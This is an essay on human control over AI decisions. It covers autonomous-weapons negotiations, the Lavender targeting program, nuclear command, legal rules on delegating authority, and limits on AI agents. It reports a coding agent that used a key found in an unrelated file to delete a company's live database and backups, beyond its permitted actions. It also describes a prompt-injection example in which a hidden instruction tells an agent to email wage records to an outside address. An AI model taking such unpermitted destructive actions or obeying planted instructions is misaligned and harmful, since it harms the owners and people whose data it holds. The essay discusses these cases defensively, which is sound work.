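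Pakistan's delegation explained the terms "judgment" and "control" in September 2025, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine. Judgment means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. A person can have one without the other. For example, a lawyer watching the video may be able to judge an attack but have no way to reach the pilot, while an operator may have a stop button but be unable to see what is happening.

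By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". In the old order "human" applied to both nouns, but in the new order it may apply only to "judgment". Portugal and Pakistan objected that a machine might then supply the control. Israel welcomed the change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session. Its delegate said that the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing control over a system in operation, whereas humans might exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. The British delegate added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls the law may require.

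Britain is right that software that keeps a drone inside the valley is a control, and it is probably more reliable than a tired operator. But a person needs to have set the boundary for a reason connected with this attack. Greece accepted the new order because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control, and the loss is small as long as that clarification remains.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

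The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the description is based on capability, it covers a drone that can do all this alone, even if its owner always keeps an operator at the controls.

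In a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, the chair also explains the difference between a specific group of targets and a category. If officers have identified a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group of targets. If they name only a class, such as rocket launchers, and the system works out which objects to attack, the system remains an autonomous weapon. The distinction is sensible because people select the targets in the first case but only describe them in the second.

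The group paid for consensus with safeguards. Comparing the June draft with the final report, 한겨레21 found that the group had removed

- the ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires,
- the demand that their operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable,
- the limit on the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself.

Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, but does not require commanders to foresee a weapon's effects in order to use it. The United States considered the ban redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection and only restated existing law. If the Americans and Austrians are both right, deleting the ban changes no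 one's duties, but it still removes a plain test that a commander could apply before launch.

The magazine also says a clause was deleted that barred systems from substantially changing their targets or mission without human approval. But hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate was still interpreting a paragraph on "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", so some version of the rule probably survived.

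The convention's member states then met for a week and on 21 November agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but their proposal failed. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, and Turkey had said on the record in September that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

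How much human control is enough is also an open question. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that human control is an important element of compliance but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Because nobody at such a meeting opposes human control, agreement on the wording is worth less than agreement on a single measurable limit would be.

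### Lavender

The best-known account of humans approving AI-generated targets in war concerns Lavender, a program that the Geneva description may not cover. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak in the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

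According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war, found that the program was right about 90% of the time, and then allowed its broad use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such connection or only a loose one. Some of them had the same name as a militant, or a phone that had once belonged to one.

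A human still had to approve each target. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name, did dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the entire list in about five working weeks. Officers mainly checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could therefore catch a mistake only when the program had marked a woman, and would miss a man marked because he had inherited the wrong phone.

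The Israeli military denied the investigation's central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that analysts must examine every target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The investigation relies on unnamed officers, and outsiders cannot inspect the approvals. But the two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests, since both describe a computer system that helps produce names and a person who must check them. They differ over how thorough the check was, and the military's rule requiring an independent examination does not show that officers had time to carry one out.

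If the officers' account is accurate, the procedure passes several of the tests above. A person approved every target, so a human was in the loop in the strict sense. Pilots dropped the bombs, so on an ordinary reading Lavender was not a weapon that engages targets without human intervention, and the "control and human judgment" clause would not apply to it. Sari notes that the reference to capability could cover parts of a wider network of sensors and software, but the report does not settle this. The procedure might even satisfy the American formula, since commanders exercised judgment over the use of force when they approved the program and chose the score above which a man became a target.

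All these formulas are meant to ensure that somebody judges whether a particular man is a fighter and whether killing him justifies the expected deaths of people around him. Nobody can do that in 20 seconds from a name and a score. The officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, so superiors had also settled the proportionality question in advance, for thousands of men at once. Only "meaningful human control" plainly excludes this procedure, and no state has to follow that formula.

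In Ukraine, many attack drones now fly the last stretch on their own. A pilot selects a target on a screen and locks on to it, and the drone continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call off the strike. This seems better than the arrangement with Lavender, because the pilot has at least seen what he is attacking. Activists say drones that choose and strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale, ABC News reported in November 2026.

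### Speed, and limits set in advance

Armed forces have a serious argument against requiring a person to approve every strike. At the final session, Ireland proposed that humans should be able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and no human has time to intervene meaningfully. A rule requiring approval would force a ship's crew to either break the rule or be hit. It would also produce the same kind of reflexive approval that the Lavender officers described.

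Russia goes further and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. They may do so in some settings, since a machine does not shoot out of fear or revenge. That is a reason to test them, but it has little bearing on who should decide to use them.

The best reply to the argument about speed accepts the facts and draws on what the International Committee of the Red Cross told the same session. It said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon. People can secure much of that control beforehand by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. A ship's defences suit this approach well. The crew can switch them on when an attack is likely, restrict them to fast objects on a collision course, and switch them off when an airliner is due. The crew makes these decisions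 minutes or hours before the shot, when there is time to think.

Limits on where and how long a weapon may operate depend on a prediction that nothing important will change before it acts. A commander can make that prediction with some confidence for a drone that searches two square kilometres of empty valley for 20 minutes, but not for one that roams a province for a month, even though both have limits on time and place. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft set no maximum for either limit. It also wanted the draft to restore the cap on the number of attacks. A cap of one would prevent a system that mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher from repeating the error.

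The type of target matters even more. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A house that soldiers use as a command post is a military objective only by use, and it stops being one when they leave, which may happen after someone has set the weapon's limits. In its working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It repeated the call on its blog after the Geneva meeting, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

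It is hard to define in advance which people are legitimate targets. A soldier, unlike a missile, can surrender, and from then on it is a crime to shoot him. Software may also learn the wrong signs. 한겨레21 gives the example of a system that has learned to recognise riflemen by the long object they carry, and attacks a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch. Whether someone is a fighter often depends on what he is doing and why, which cannot be determined from a list of features written beforehand.

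The argument about speed does not justify the use of Lavender either. According to the investigation, the army often tracked the men to their homes and bombed them there at night. Officers were short of time because there were so many names and superiors were pressing for more, not because they had to stop an incoming missile within 20 seconds. Commanders could have given them an hour for each name by approving fewer attacks.

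A workable division therefore leaves the selection of human targets to a person who has time to examine each case, and lets machines attack military objects on their own within tight limits on place, time and number. An army would have to forgo some attacks on people. An army that believes its software identifies fighters better than its officers do will think this is giving up too much, but that belief tends to rest on measurements like the check on Lavender, which treated intelligence files as correct.

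### Nuclear weapons

The principle is less controversial for nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such joint statement. It is not a treaty and includes no means of verification, and Russia, which has more warheads than China, took no part in it.

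The following month the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action, or the checks that confirm an order comes from the command authorities. The UN General Assembly addressed the wider risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications in a resolution in late 2025, but its resolutions do not bind states.

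The Lima statement covers only the last decision in a chain. Before it, satellites and radars detect a launch, software and officers assess whether it is real, and advisers present the options. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and the president may have less than ten minutes to decide once the warning reaches him. Suppose an AI system reports an attack with 97% confidence and recommends one of three responses. The president can reject the recommendation, but he has almost no way to check whether the missiles exist, so real authority lies with the system that produced the warning. Both governments could build such a system without violating the statement.

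The United States used broader wording in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The word "informing" covers warning and advice, but an officer who passes on an alarm he cannot check would still satisfy the commitment. He needs a second source that does not depend on the same software, such as radar data to compare with a satellite's report, and the authority to call an alarm false, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

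## Establishing who may delegate and writing the mandate

Once an institution has settled which decisions an AI system may take, someone who holds the power to take those decisions must delegate them. A team leader at the benefits office who may not cancel a debt herself cannot authorise an agent to cancel one. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for an industry body that develops digital-identity standards, Bucci and Lu state the general rule that no automated system generates authority of its own. It can only exercise authority that comes from someone who holds the right to act, or who has received it from someone who does.

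Checking an agent's authority means tracing the grants back from the agent to the person who switched it on, then to whoever authorised that person, and eventually to a statute, a contract or an owner. If any grant is missing, the agent has no authority, however accurate its work is.

### Passing on a power

A delegate may not delegate further without permission. This rule rests on the idea that a legislature that gives a power to a particular body has chosen that body to exercise it. In 1953 the English Court of Appeal applied the rule to the suspension of a group of dockers. The National Dock Labour Board had lawfully delegated its disciplinary powers to local boards, but the London board let its port manager suspend the dockers. The court found the suspensions void because nothing allowed the local board to pass the power on, and the local board could not validate them by approving them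 afterwards. On that reasoning, an office that discovers in December that its agent has been setting debts without authority cannot validate the year's debts by signing a mandate.

The rule also applies to outside bodies. In 1921 a court struck down a county council's condition that cinemas show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors. The Board was a private body, and the court found that the council had handed over its own licensing power. A few years later another council used much the same condition but kept the right to allow exceptions, and the court upheld it. A benefits office that adopts a contractor's definition of an overpayment should be able to depart from that definition.

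A decision-maker can also formally hold a power while someone else exercises it. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) describes a planning minister whose policy was to refuse permission whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that the planning minister had not made the decision that Parliament had made him responsible for. A reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes is open to the same objection. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that using such a system could still be lawful if the official can show real oversight, by much the same test that Europe's data protection authorities apply under Article 22.

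### Carltona and software

Ministers could not govern if they had to take every decision themselves. During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a food factory, and its owner, Carltona Ltd, complained that an official had made the decision instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal held in 1943 that officials may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what those officials do, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior. This is known as the Carltona principle, though it is not strictly delegation. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the decision is legally the minister's own.

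Casale argues that courts should treat handing a decision to a machine-learning system as a Carltona transfer, in which an official acts as the minister's alter ego. She favours this mainly because such transfers have limits. A judge who cannot work out how a model reached its result can still ask whether the minister was entitled to give it the decision. Casale draws three limits from the cases.

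- Some decisions are too serious to pass on. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the Secretary of State had not considered it personally.
- The official must be senior enough. In a deportation case the judges accepted two immigration inspectors who had 22 and 24 years of experience.
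- The line of responsibility must be unbroken. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prison staff could not keep prisoners in solitary confinement beyond 72 hours in the Secretary of State's name, since the rule existed to make someone outside the prison check.

The first limit may be narrower than it looks. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, considers the Adams ruling consistent with earlier cases and unlikely to have far-reaching consequences. The second limit is hard to apply to software. Consistent output, which Casale suggests might substitute for years of experience, can be consistently wrong. The third is the most useful for AI, because many public bodies buy their systems from companies that don't answer to a minister.

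Sales is more cautious. He said in November 2025 that nobody can assume the principle extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes delegating to a machine. He thinks an official should first ask whether she has the legal power to make decisions in this way. He expects less difficulty where a person actively decides with the machine's help.

His caution seems justified. Carltona works because the official belongs to the department, can face discipline, and can notice that a case ought to go higher. An AI agent can be told to escalate certain cases, but somebody has to think of those cases beforehand. Refusing the extension would also protect claimants better than granting it with Casale's limits, because a department would then need a statute before fully automating anything.

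In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already permits computers to make benefits decisions, but presumes that a human is responsible for operating them, as Counsel's *Good decision-making* explains. The article warns that a fully automated process with little human oversight may fall outside that permission. Parliament passed the section long before large language models existed, so it is unclear how much supervision a court would now require. The Law Commission of England and Wales is examining whether automated public decisions need new legislation. It said that they had no specific legal framework and that creating one could reasonably be called the most significant current challenge in public law, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

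### Pintarich and the letter that decided nothing

Even where an official has full authority, a computer can produce a letter that looks like a decision when nobody has made one. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An officer spoke to both men, typed some details into a template for bulk letters and, without reading the result, had the system send it. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

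The officer testified that he had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got in. He had not considered waiving the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive that much.

All three judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle everything, but two ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to waive the interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the office had produced only the outward expression. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases unlikely to arise often. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused leave to appeal in October 2018 because it saw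 insufficient prospects of success.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote, since machines already made many decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. If the officer had dictated a letter, received a wrong version from the typist and signed it unread, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. Kerr also doubted that cases like this one would stay rare, and noted that the bank had relied on the letter too.

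The majority's rule causes problems when an office uses an agent. Suppose the agent tells the woman with the €1,200 letter that she owes nothing further, and no official has considered her case. Under that rule, the office might still claim the money a year later. The rule could also hurt the office, because she might argue that a demand nobody thought about is not a decision and creates no debt. But then she might have nothing to appeal against. Kerr's test lets people rely on what the office tells them. A software fault could then bind the office to thousands of waivers, though he noted that the law has separate ways of correcting mistaken decisions, one of which the tax office had chosen not to use. Since the office gains from sending letters in bulk, it seems fair that it should bear the risk of such faults.

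### The Australian repair

Australian legislators can avoid the problem by writing the machine into the statute. Guidance for officials who prepare bills, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), requires express legislative authority wherever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. The bill must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Usually it provides that whatever the system decides counts as that person's decision. (The guidance then lists, among the possible nominees, a legal entity such as an agency, which is hardly a natural person.)

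Such a clause supplies the decision-maker whom the court could not find in Pintarich's case, but only through a fiction. It treats a chief executive as the author of 100,000 decisions she has never seen. Claimants then know whom to sue, but she has no more real authority over the outcomes than before.

The fiction is harder to accept when the decision involves judgment. In May 2026 the Australian government introduced a bill to permit automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney objected that the bill expressly covers decisions involving discretion and evaluation, and that it would let a system decide what support a person needs while leaving the content of the safeguards to later guidance (UTS, 2026). The *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing,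 2026) describes protections and requirements for how decisions are automated. The bill was still before the Senate in August 2026.

General reform has been slower. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to require human oversight and rights of review across the federal government, as reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). According to the September report *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill and is still consulting on its own framework.

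### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped citizens obtain documents from the government's online portal. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders, and that this would free them of corruption. The government did not explain at the time who would oversee Diella's work.

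Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to be a member of parliament, and a program is not. The president's decree therefore made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, Diella, so legal responsibility stays with him. Parliament can question him or vote him out, whereas losing office would not penalize a program. If Diella picks the wrong bidder, the losing company needs to know which official's decision it can challenge, and Diella's title does not identify that official.

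There were still people behind the system, despite its title. In December 2025 prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella, and her deputy, placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concern the agency's own contracts and do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But whoever sets a procurement system's criteria and controls its data can favour a bidder without signing an award. A useful decree would have named those people and stated what they were allowed to change.

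### Five conditions, and the person who never agreed

A lawful chain of authority may still be a bad arrangement. In September 2026 Alexandru Mateescu of the University of Paris 1 proposed five conditions for legitimate delegation to an AI agent. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* gives each condition a test question about the user, the person who hands over the task. The last column below adds what a benefits claimant would need for the same condition to protect her.

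| Condition | Mateescu's test for the user | What the claimant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Can users determine what they delegate, and change or revoke it? | A law that gives the office this power over her |
| Bounded scope | Does the system's authority have clear limits? | Limits she can read and hold the office to |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the system did and why? | The reasons and records in her own case |
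| Contestability | Can users interrupt, challenge or reverse its actions? | A chance to object before the office takes her money |
| Preserved human capacities | Do users keep enough practice to supervise and judge? | Officials who can still work out an overpayment themselves |

The conditions fit Mateescu's main example, Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which lets people have an AI system book a restaurant or buy tickets. The user chooses the task, pays for the tickets and bears the loss if the date is wrong. Her permission is enough because nearly everything at stake is hers.

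In the benefits case, the user is the office. It passes all five tests in the middle column because it can switch the agent on and off, cap its powers, read its logs, reverse debts the agent has raised and train staff. Yet the woman may receive a demand with no reasons and no address for objections. Mateescu set out to protect the agency of users, so leaving her out is a limit of the framework rather than a mistake. But the limit is a large one for consequential decisions, because most of them affect someone other than the user.

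Asking for the claimant's consent would not solve the problem, because consent means as little here as it does under Article 22. A decision about her is justified by a power the office already holds over her, and the office cannot enlarge that power by delegating it. Similarly, a landlord can have a software agent write to his tenants, but his right to evict them depends on the lease and the courts, not on the permissions he gives the software.

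The fifth condition is the easiest to neglect, because skills fade slowly. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, but acknowledges that the survey did not cover delegation to agents. It also cannot show whether using the tools weakened people's critical thinking or weaker critical thinkers used the tools more. Even without the survey, there is a practical worry that if new officials only ever see finished calculations, in a few years the office may have nobody who can tell when one is wrong.

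### A one-page mandate

In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026), a professor of information systems, provides a form for such a grant. He calls it a delegation contract, but it is an internal record with no force as a legal agreement. The form covers the system's version, its owner, permitted and prohibited actions, conditions for handing a case to a person, and how to switch the system off. It has no field for the legal basis. That matters little for his example, a company answering questions about its own invoices, but a public office has to establish the legal basis first.

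The mandate below is for the invented benefits office. The statute, names and dates are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 12 of the Benefits Recovery Act. The director may recover overpayments and may act through officials. The Act does not provide for automated decisions, so an official decides on every demand. |
| Delegator | The director of the benefits office, who holds the power under section 12. |
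| Accountable owner | Eva Lindner, director, who approved this mandate on 1 February 2027. If she leaves, the agent stops until her successor signs. |
| System and version | Overpayment agent, release 3.1, with the instructions of 12 January 2027 and the office's own list of what counts as income. |
| Permitted actions | Read wage and benefit records. Ask claimants for missing documents. Close a case if the records show no overpayment. Draft demands for repayment. |
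| Reserved decisions | Waiving a debt for hardship, stopping a benefit, referring a case for prosecution, and changing what counts as income. |
| Limits | At most 400 letters a day. No passing of tasks to other agents. Every letter discloses the use of AI and explains how to reach an official. |
| Reviewer | An official on the attached roster, who approves, changes or rejects each demand before it goes out. |
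| Expiry and withdrawal | Ends on 31 January 2028. Any reviewer may suspend the agent at once, and only the director may restart it. A change of model, instructions or data source suspends it until she approves the new version. |

Stating the legal basis accurately rules out some actions. For instance, setting debts of up to €500 without an official cannot be listed as a permitted action until the legislature changes the Act. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission found unlawful, ran for years without an adequate legal basis.

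Eva Lindner is both the delegator and the accountable owner here. The delegator entry refers to her post, because the law gives the power to the post, which continues when its holder leaves. The owner entry names Lindner herself, because she can explain why she approved release 3.1. Holmström would make the manager closest to the daily work the owner and have a senior colleague approve how independently the agent may act. The owner would then know more about the work, but in a public office this is safe only if the manager has lawful authority to approve the delegation and the power to stop it.

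The mandate has a version field because the director approved a particular system after seeing how it performed. If the supplier replaces the model in May, her approval does not cover the replacement. The limit of 400 letters is just the present daily caseload, and a considered limit would start from how much harm the office is prepared to risk.

The agent's system access also has to match its mandate. Bucci and Lu point out that a technical credential may record that a system can perform a class of actions but not the purposes and conditions attached to them. If the mandate reserves the decision to stop payments for a person but the agent's account can still stop them, the mandate alone can't prevent the agent from doing so, and the office should remove that access.

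### Authority that nobody granted

Many offices will find that their agent already has more authority than anyone remembers giving it. Holmström describes how this happens through default settings, access rights and targets for speed. In the benefits office, for example, the agent might start in January by drafting letters that officials copy into the mail system. In March an update puts a "send" button under each draft. In June a team leader with a backlog of 2,000 cases turns on "approve all" for debts under €200. In September the supplier changes a default so that the system automatically sends any draft nobody opens within a day. The agent now sets debts alone, after a series of time-saving changes that did not look like grants of public power.

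A single purchase can have the same effect. When the office buys a product in which a contractor has already decided what counts as income, the contractor's choices take effect once the system goes live. The buyer is responsible for testing those choices. Casale notes that when a man challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the force could not rely on the manufacturer's view that the system did not discriminate.

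Delegation through habit is harder to see because nothing in the software changes. Reviewers find that the agent is usually right and start to approve its drafts faster. The director sees few corrections and does not replace two reviewers who retire. Eventually the office has too few staff to examine every case, so the agent's proposals become decisions.

Good performance makes this drift more likely. Holmström regards a capable system without clear terms as the most hazardous combination, because its success encourages the office to use it more widely. He recommends requiring a new authorisation whenever a system moves from drafting to sending, or from reading a record to changing it. For a system already in use, the office can list everything the agent's account can send, change or delete, and look for the line in the mandate that permits each action. Where there is no such line, the office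 withdraws the access first and then asks whether anyone entitled to grant it wants to do so.

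## Setting limits on what the AI may do

Even after the office removes access that nobody granted, the agent still has the powers in its mandate, and these need limits. An agent that may draft demands for repayment could draft 10,000 overnight, or one for €120,000. The office can write a limit into the agent's instructions, or build it into the systems that carry out the agent's commands. An accident at a small software company in April 2026 shows the difference.

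### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where programmers try out changes. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars.

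The agent's instructions prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. Crane still considers the rule broken, and the agent said the same when he asked it for an explanation. That explanation is weak evidence, since *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that an AI system's account of its own actions may not match what caused them. The instruction did not protect the data, whether because the agent disregarded it or because it had a gap.

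A technical limit would have worked in both cases. Crane had created the key only to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his account. If it had worked only for domains, Railway's servers would have refused the deletion regardless of what the agent had concluded. Crane says Railway offered no way to narrow a key. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users could limit a key to a single project or environment, but admits that this option was not obvious when creating one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes a key limited to changing domains.

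A delay before deletion would also have helped. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but it carried out commands from programs at once. Railway recovered the data and, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Other users are still exposed to such accidents. In November, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

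### Seven kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the invented benefits office | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read records, ask for documents, close cases, draft demands | The agent stops a benefit or refers a case for prosecution |
| Value per action | No demand above €5,000 | A misplaced decimal point turns €1,200 into €120,000 |
| Rate | At most 50 demands a day | A fault reaches thousands of people before anyone notices |
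| Duration | Access to a file ends after 30 days | Someone misuses access that the office has forgotten |
| Data and tools | Wage and benefit records, but no health records and no web browsing | The agent leaks a diagnosis or follows instructions planted on a website |
| Reversibility | Approved demands wait 48 hours before posting | A letter goes out before anyone can recall it |
| Return to a person | Two people with the same name, a missing record, a claimant who reports an illness | The agent decides a case that its rules do not fit |

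Each limit has gaps. An agent that may not demand more than €5,000 could send the same claimant three demands for €4,000 each, so the office also needs a cap on the total per person. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget for each session that includes ceilings on cumulative damage and on irreversible effects. The infrastructure around the agent tracks the totals, and the agent cannot negotiate the ceilings. Waiting 48 hours before posting a letter helps only if somebody checks the letters in that time.

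Conditions for returning a case to a person are the hardest to enforce. Software can easily hold back every demand above €5,000. But a rule to hold back "anything unusual" relies on the agent to recognise what is unusual, so it is still only an instruction. The office can partly avoid this by having a separate program check plain facts, such as whether two people share a name and date of birth.

### How much a fault can cost

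A simple product shows how much an office stands to lose from a fault:

exposure = value per action × actions per day × days until someone notices.

Suppose an update makes the benefits office's agent count yearly bonuses as monthly pay, the reviewers miss the error, and ten working days pass before anyone notices. If the agent sends 400 repayment demands a day, averaging €1,200 each, it could wrongly demand up to €4.8 million (€1,200 × 400 × 10). A cap of 50 demands a day would reduce this to €600,000.

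These sums are the most that could be wrong. At the office's usual error rate of 4%, 160 of the 4,000 demands would be wrong, totalling €192,000. But that rate applies to ordinary mistakes, whereas a faulty update can affect every case.

Lowering the other two factors also helps. If an official recalculated a few random demands each day and caught the fault after two days, the exposure at the full rate would be €960,000, and nobody would have to wait for a decision. If the agent handled only debts of up to €500, it would prepare about 240 a day, averaging €250, and the exposure over ten days would be €600,000, the same as with the cap of 50. However, up to 2,400 people could then receive a wrong demand, compared with 500 under the cap, so the office should measure exposure in people as well as euros.

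The formula works best for harms that add up. It would have been of little use to PocketOS, because a single action destroyed everything. A rate limit is useless against that kind of mistake. Only restricting the action or making it reversible would help.

A cap on demands also causes delay. At 50 a day, the agent would process 12,500 cases a year and leave 87,500 to officials or in the queue. Those cases include people who are still being overpaid each month and will owe more by the time the letter arrives. But the cap would slow the agent to a pace that people can check. The ten reviewers, who have 60 hours a day between them, could spend 72 minutes on each of the agent's demands instead of nine. Dykstra observes that organisations designed their reviews and sign-offs for the pace of human work, and that agents produce more than those reviews can handle.

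A temporary cap causes much less delay than a permanent one. The office could limit the agent to 50 demands a day for ten working days after each update, which would delay 3,500 cases worth €4.2 million. If the agent then issued 500 a day, it would clear the backlog in 35 working days, but the reviewers would have only about seven minutes per case during that time. The cap has to last at least as long as the office usually takes to notice a fault, or it will usually end before the fault is found.

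### Why access permissions do not express purpose

As Bucci and Lu noted, an access permission may not specify the purpose it was granted for. Suppose an official asks the agent to summarise one woman's file for an appeal. A document in the file contains a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to email the wage records of everyone at her employer to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent complies, every step passes the permission check, because its account is allowed to read wage records and send email.

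*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) traces the problem to credentials that legitimately allow more than the user's request requires. It proposes a separate layer that derives a certificate of what the task covers from the official's request. The layer then hides the tools the task does not need and checks each action the agent proposes against the certificate. The certificate can only narrow the account's existing permissions. If the official asked for a summary, the layer would hide the email tool, so the agent could not use it to carry out the planted instruction.

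*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should grant authority for tasks rather than for tools, and that nothing an agent reads should add to its authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that permission to open a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. An office can also withhold a credential altogether. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested a system that sets permissions when someone assigns a task, and argues that even a highly capable agent cannot misuse a credential withheld at that point. Withholding a credential would protect PocketOS only if nobody had left an older key in a file.

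All of these designs need someone to translate a request into permissions, and requests are vague. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which does not specify a spending limit, whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, or who may see the traveller's passport. If a language model fills in those details, its guess determines what the agent may do. An office that makes consequential decisions can avoid this by having officials write permissions in advance for a short list of task types, such as checking an overpayment or preparing an appeal. The office would have to add a type for each new kind of task, but the agent's authority would not depend on a model's interpretation of one sentence.

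*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists questions for reviewing an agent's permissions and finds that most deployments have no satisfactory answer to two of them. One is whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its own intent. The other is whether two tools that are harmless separately, such as reading records and sending email, could together disclose more than the task requires.

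### Passing authority to other agents

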